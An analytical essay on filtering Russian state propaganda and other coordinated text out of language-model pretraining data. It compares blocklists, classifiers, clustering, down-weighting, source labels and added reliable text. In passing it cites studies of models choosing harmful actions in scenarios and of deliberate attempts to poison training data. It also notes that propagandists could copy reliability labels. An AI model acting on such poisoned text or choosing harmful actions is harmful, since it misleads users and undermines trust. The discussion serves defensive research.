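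The smaller language models tended to flag any page on the relevant topic, including neutral reports. The human coders had some of the same difficulty. Two coders disagreed on 25% of the pages about the narrative that the Russian economy was prospering despite sanctions, but on only 4% of those about the narrative that gay soldiers weakened the Ukrainian army. When they disagreed, a third coder usually decided that the page did not support the narrative.

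SWARM measures whether a page supports a narrative, not whether it belongs to a campaign. One page the blocklist missed was a commentary in the German daily taz, which argued that sanctions hurt Europe instead of Russia. Its author may simply believe this. Of the 251 missed documents, 173 were on the sites of mainstream news organizations, governments, international organizations or fact-checkers. If none of those came from a campaign, the blocklist found 137 of the remaining 215 supporting documents, or 64%. The true figure is uncertain because mainstream sites can also carry scripted text.

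The blocklist's low precision is misleading for a similar reason. A page on a Russian state outlet counts as an error if it supports none of the 20 narratives, but a developer might want to exclude it anyway.

### Ten million wrong removals

Even an accurate filter would make many mistakes in a large corpus. Suppose that one million of a billion documents, or 0.1%, come from campaigns. A filter with 90% recall would remove 900,000 of the campaign documents. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the other 999 million, it would remove about 10 million more. Only about one in 12 removed documents would come from a campaign, just as a bot detector can flag more humans than bots when bots are rare.

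The corpus would still be much cleaner. Campaign text would fall from 0.1% of documents to about 0.01%. In general, if a filter has recall $r$ and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the other documents, it multiplies the ratio of campaign documents to other documents by

$$\frac{1-r}{1-f}.$$

Here that is 0.1/0.99, or about a tenth. Losing 1% of the honest text would probably do little harm to a model's general ability. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed more than 8% of a corpus to keep a model from learning dangerous biology and found no loss of unrelated abilities.

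However, the mistakes would not be spread evenly over the corpus. A filter for Russian propaganda would rarely flag a cake recipe, but it might flag a Ukrainian reporter's article that quotes a Russian general at length. Suppose that 20 million honest documents concern the war in Ukraine and that they account for half of the 10 million mistakes. The filter would then remove a quarter of the honest text about the war. The remaining text on the subject would contain a smaller share of propaganda, but the model would have less to learn from.

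The error rates in SWARM come only from searches about the 20 narratives, so they apply to pages on those subjects, not to a whole corpus. If such pages make up 20 million of the billion documents and include all the campaign text, a filter as accurate as GPT-5.4 would remove 700,000 campaign documents and about 900,000 others, a far better ratio than one in 12. It would leave 300,000 campaign documents, which could be enough to affect a model's answers if they concentrated on a few obscure claims.

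### The cost of reading everything

Running a large language model over a whole corpus is expensive. A language model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to read a token and about six to train on it. If a classifier with $N_c$ parameters reads $D_c$ tokens, and the developer trains a model with $N_m$ parameters on $D_m$ tokens, the cost of filtering as a share of the cost of training is roughly

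$$\frac{2\,N_c\,D_c}{6\,N_m\,D_m}.$$

A classifier as large as the model would add a third to the compute needed for training, even if it read only the final corpus. For a 100-billion-parameter model, a classifier with a billion parameters would add about 3%, even if it read ten times as much text as the model trains on.

O'Brien and colleagues reduced the computation needed for filtering by searching for keywords first. Only documents containing at least two listed terms, such as "pathogen", went on to a small classifier, which used 0.83% as much computation as training. About 92% of the pretraining documents never reached it. In their strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search flagged.

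Keyword filtering would work less well for propaganda. A list of technical terms separates virology from most other writing, but words such as "NATO" and "sanctions" appear in ordinary news as often as in propaganda. Keywords could still reduce computation by selecting pages on relevant subjects for a more careful classifier to check.

Checking documents more carefully doesn't guarantee a better corpus. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic researchers tried to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their best classifier used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had an F1 of 0.96, but it was too expensive to run on the whole corpus. A much smaller model scored 0.94. When the researchers used the small model to select documents and Sonnet to check them, the combined filter slightly increased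 the trained model's knowledge of these weapons.

Chen and colleagues suspect that the test documents were the problem, because language models had written them and they did not resemble real web pages. A developer filtering for propaganda could make the same mistake by testing a classifier only on obvious examples. The most direct check is to train small models on the filtered and unfiltered text and compare their answers.

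### Matching known text and clustering copies

A developer with a collection of a campaign's articles can search the corpus for the same wording, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese government scripts. This finds copies on any domain. CheckFirst's archive of 15 million Pravda articles would be an obvious starting point. The comparison needs no large language model, so it takes far less compute than running one on every page.

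The threshold determines what else the search removes. Take a campaign article of 300 words, which contains 296 five-word sequences, and a web page with 900 sequences. If the page reprints the whole article, their similarity on Waight and colleagues' measure is

$$\frac{296}{\sqrt{296 \times 900}} \approx 0.57.$$

If the page is a fact-check that quotes 60 words of the article, the two share 56 sequences and the similarity is 0.11. A threshold of 0.2 would therefore remove the reprint and keep the fact-check. It would also remove a fact-check that quoted twice as much, and would probably keep a campaign article that a language model had reworded. Because Pravda copies so much from TASS and other outlets, its archive would also match honest news stories that used the same agency text.

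Clustering can find coordinated copies without a list of known articles. Deduplication already groups near-identical pages, but developers normally keep one page from each group and discard the information about the others. They could instead record how many domains carried the text and how quickly it spread, then review cases such as a hundred unrelated local news sites publishing the same article within an hour.

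News agencies and press release services also produce many copies of the same text, so a high number of copies is a better reason to investigate than to delete. Clustering misses campaigns that reword each article. It would take little extra computing, since the developer has to compare the pages for deduplication anyway, but people would have to examine the suspicious clusters.

The developer could combine clusters with a blocklist. If an RT article also appears on a website about grilling, the two pages fall into one cluster, and RT's domain identifies the likely source of both. Dropping the whole cluster would remove copies that a blocklist alone would miss. However, the developer would have to check which page came first, because RT also publishes other people's text, such as official statements.

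### Comments and earlier versions of a page

These methods have trouble with short comments, which are too small a part of a page to affect its similarity score or its domain's reputation. Graf and colleagues propose separating comments from the article during text extraction. The developer could then drop all comments or filter them separately. This requires the page's original HTML, not just the extracted text.

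Dropping all comments would take little computing and remove the planted ones, but it would also remove examples of how people argue and explain things to each other. A separate filter for comments would keep more of this discussion, but a classifier has very little evidence to use when it judges a single comment.

Graf and colleagues also suggest giving less weight to pages that let anyone post without an account. These pages are the easiest places to plant text, but the method also penalizes honest small blogs and does nothing about campaigns that register accounts.

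They also propose comparing snapshots of the same page from different crawls. If a blog post from 2019 suddenly gains 40 comments in 2025, the developer could treat the new text as suspect. But real readers also comment on old posts, especially when a subject returns to the news. The check can't detect spam that was already on a page when it was first crawled, or new articles that a campaign publishes itself.

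Comparing snapshots would also take more work than most filters, because the developer would need to line up versions of a page from many crawls before deduplication discards the older ones. Graf and colleagues have not tested any of these proposals. They add that website owners could reduce the problem by requiring accounts or limiting how fast people can post. WordPress runs many of the comment sections they found, so changes to WordPress could protect many sites at once.

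### How TildeOpen filtered Russian text

One developer, the Latvian language technology company Tilde, has described a filter aimed specifically at state propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 30 billion parameters, trained on two trillion tokens in 34 European languages. Tilde's researchers knew of no earlier model whose developers had filtered propaganda in this way.

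The researchers first used blocklists to remove known sources of disinformation in every language. The lists included outlets under European Union sanctions, the Pravda network and sites that Latvia's media regulator had restricted. They describe this step as a legal obligation rather than an editorial choice. The sanctions they cite ban broadcasting and distributing the outlets' content, but it is less clear whether the sanctions also ban training a model on it.

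The researchers still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so they sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters with Latent Dirichlet Allocation, a statistical method that finds groups of words that often occur together. They dropped the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents. The final corpus has 77.5 billion Russian tokens, so if the removed documents were of average length, they contained about four billion tokens, over 40% as many as all the unique Latvian text in the corpus.

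Bergmanis and colleagues justify this step by citing Russian law. Since March 2022, people who publicly oppose the war have faced up to 15 years in prison, and since 2023 Russia has restricted positive statements about LGBT people much more tightly. Russian web text on these subjects is one-sided because the state punishes other views, not because the public agrees. The researchers contrast Russian with the other languages in their corpus, whose speakers can publish competing views.

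They also cite the estimate of 3.6 million Pravda articles and NewsGuard's chatbot audit, but the argument from Russian law doesn't depend on these less reliable figures.

But topic clusters don't separate articles by which side they take. A cluster about the war could contain both a Kremlin speech and an exiled newspaper's investigation of Russian war crimes, and the filter would remove both. If it removes the same share of propaganda and honest writing on a subject, then $r$ and $f$ are equal and the ratio of propaganda to honest writing doesn't change. The model benefits from training on less Russian text about the subject, because text in Polish, Ukrainian and other languages then has more influence on what it learns. But it also loses some of the Russian-language dissent that the law has already made scarce.

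Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, for example from forum discussions. They did not test whether the filter changed the model's beliefs, and they warn that the model may still repeat Russian propaganda. They explain that training a second 30-billion-parameter model without the filter would have cost too much, and that the usual tests of political bias don't cover most of their languages. They could have run a smaller experiment by training two small models, one with the removed clusters and one without, and comparing their answers to questions about the war.

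### Who decides what counts as propaganda

*TildeOpen* shows how easily a propaganda filter can end up removing text by topic. A Latvian company had good reason to distrust Russian writing about the war, but it also removed clusters on history and LGBT subjects from the Russian training data. Someone else could use the same pipeline to remove other topics by changing the list of keywords.

*Position* (2026) argues that alignment researchers are unintentionally building a toolkit for censors, and its objection applies to data filtering in general. According to the paper, keyword filters and domain blocks can remove particular facts or historical events, and classifiers can remove whole viewpoints. Better language models are also making such classifiers easier to build. Users of a filtered model may never notice, because the model can't provide information that was removed from its training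 data.

The main argument for filtering is that an unfiltered corpus isn't neutral either. Governments have already shaped it by publishing their own text in bulk and by punishing people who contradict them. A developer who leaves the corpus alone accepts the results of that censorship. Developers also already filter heavily for quality, and nobody proposes that they train on every page they collect.

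Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different filters. Removing text because its source is hidden requires no judgement about whether it is true or which side it supports. Facebook chose this approach for its rule on inauthentic behaviour. A developer can apply it to copies of a known campaign's articles. It is much harder to apply to a page of unknown origin, so classifiers tend to rely on the page's argument instead, and can put an opinion piece in taz in the same category as a Kremlin website.

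Publishing the blocklist, the keywords and a sample of the removed documents would let outsiders check for such mistakes. Bergmanis and colleagues at least describe their criteria, while large commercial developers have disclosed less. O'Brien and colleagues found that several had mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked.

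### What filtering for other harms shows

The best evidence that filtering changes a model comes from work on dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered text. The models trained on filtered text had much less knowledge of the biology selected for removal, and they remained resistant to relearning it through 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of the removed kind of text. Methods applied after pretraining failed after far less such training.

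The effect can also be modest. Chen and colleagues report a 33% reduction in harmful capabilities, which corresponds to a drop from 33.7% to 30.8% on a multiple-choice test. Guessing would give 25%, so filtering removed 2.9 of the model's 8.7 points above chance.

Filtering can be more precise if it removes words and passages instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried both approaches on medical text. At their largest model size, 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model needed about a thirtieth as much computation to predict medical text as well as a model trained with document filtering, and less than a seven-thousandth as much to match one trained with token filtering. Token filtering also did less damage to the models' knowledge of biology, a related subject the researchers wanted to preserve.

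This could be useful for coordinated text, which often occupies only part of a page. A developer could hide one planted comment and keep the blog post above it. Rathi and Radford also found that an inaccurate classifier can still work if the developer lowers its threshold to catch more of the unwanted text, though this also removes more of the text the developer wants to keep. But their classifier looked for medical writing, which has a distinctive vocabulary. Its success is weak evidence that a classifier would work for propaganda, because a false sentence about a battle can use the same words as a true one.

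O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise knowledge, which a model learns from a small number of documents, and poorly for general tendencies such as toxicity. Coordinated text can affect both. The claim that Azov fighters burned an effigy of Trump is specific, and a model could learn it from only a few sources, so removing those sources might be enough to prevent that. A general sympathy for a government can come from millions of ordinary articles, and no filter for campaign text would remove them all.

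More recent evidence suggests that filtering can somewhat change a model's tendencies. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, removed most discussion of AI from a corpus and trained a model on the rest. When told that it was an AI assistant, the model chose the harmful action in 31% of scenarios, compared with 45% for a model trained on the unfiltered text. This required removing about 9% of the pretraining data.

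The goal is also easier when filtering out dangerous knowledge than when filtering out propaganda. Developers want the model to be ignorant of dangerous subjects, or at least to refuse to answer questions about them. *DETER* (2026) proposes using the excluded text to make a model harder to retrain on the subject later. But a chatbot that answers questions about Ukraine needs to know what the Kremlin claims and why the claims are false. If a filter removes fact-checks along with propaganda, the model may be less able to correct a user who has read a false story.

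Filtering the pretraining corpus also does not protect a chatbot that searches the web. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information when the researchers put it in the prompt, and a chatbot could similarly repeat a Pravda article it found in a search. The developer would need to filter the search results too.

### Lower weights

A developer who doubts a document can use it less often in training instead of removing it. In the billion-document example, giving each flagged document a tenth of the normal weight would reduce the campaign's share from 0.1% to about 0.02%. Removing the flagged documents would reduce it further, to 0.01%, but the 10 million documents that the filter wrongly flagged would then have no influence on training.

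Some developers already repeat their best pages, and they could easily leave suspicious pages out of that repetition. This would limit the suspicious pages' influence without deleting anything, but it might not help much against an obscure claim that nothing else in the corpus contradicts.

### Source labels

A developer can also keep a document and label it with its source. Without a label, a model has to infer the source mainly from the writing style, as *The SMeL Test* points out. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, the label is the page's web address. The researchers left the addresses out for the last 10% of training, so the model also worked without them. Adding a suitable address to a prompt could then steer the model's answers. A model trained this way might learn that certain claims are typical of Pravda sites without treating them as generally true,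 but the researchers did not test this.

Chen and colleagues decided against labeling information about weapons because the model would still learn it and a user might extract it. This is less of a drawback for propaganda, because a model that has learned both a claim and its source can explain them.

However, a model can rely too heavily on labels. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions in which a high reward score always marked the correct option. When they moved the high score to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97–100% of the time on one set of questions. The models still answered most questions correctly without the score, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. If a model learned to depend on a label for reliable sources in the same way, a propagandist could copy the label onto a web page that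 a chatbot might retrieve.

Labels that a model sees only when it answers have much less effect. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), six models received search results and instructions to consider the labels on them. The models adopted the information in 81.9% of cases when it had no label and in 78.0% when a label rated its reliability as low. Naming the source as X or Reddit made almost no difference.

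*Safety Pretraining* suggests rewriting unsafe web text in a safer context as another way to keep it. A developer could turn a campaign article into an account of who published its claim and what is known to be wrong with it. This would preserve the information a chatbot needs to correct the claim, but a language model would have to identify the falsehood reliably, and a mistake would put the wrong verdict into the corpus.

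### Adding reliable text

Adding good text may work better than removing bad text. Tice and colleagues also trained a model on the unfiltered corpus plus AI-written documents in which AI systems behaved well. These documents made up about 1% of the training data. The model chose the harmful action in 9% of scenarios, compared with 31% after filtering and 45% with neither change. It also improved on test questions for which the researchers had generated no documents, and much of the improvement remained after post-training.

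Adding the documents only during the last tenth of base-model training produced most of the benefit. If this also holds for factual claims, a developer who discovers a campaign late could respond without restarting training. But the experiment used a very large amount of text, averaging about 2,800 documents for each test question that had any. It also concerned how an AI should behave, where the developer can decide on the right answer, whereas for a disputed event someone first has to find out what happened.

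The amount of reliable text needed to dilute coordinated text depends on how much text a subject already has. The village in the earlier example appears on 1,000 pages, 400 of them from Pravda. Removing 90% of the Pravda pages would reduce their share from 40% to about 6%. Adding 1,000 reliable pages instead would reduce it to 20%, and about 5,400 would be needed to reach 6%. Combining filtering with added reliable text therefore makes sense for neglected subjects.

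The added pages also have to form a coherent account. O'Brien and colleagues tried to plant false biology in a model with AI-written documents and failed, possibly because they had written each document separately. Thousands of disconnected corrections might have equally little effect. A developer who generates thousands of articles to support one view is also using the same technique as a propagandist.

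Translating existing journalism or paying for new reporting would avoid some of this, but would cost more. If no independent reporter has reached the village, there may be nothing reliable to add, and the developer can honestly supply only pages saying that Russia's defence ministry claims to have captured it and that nobody has confirmed this.
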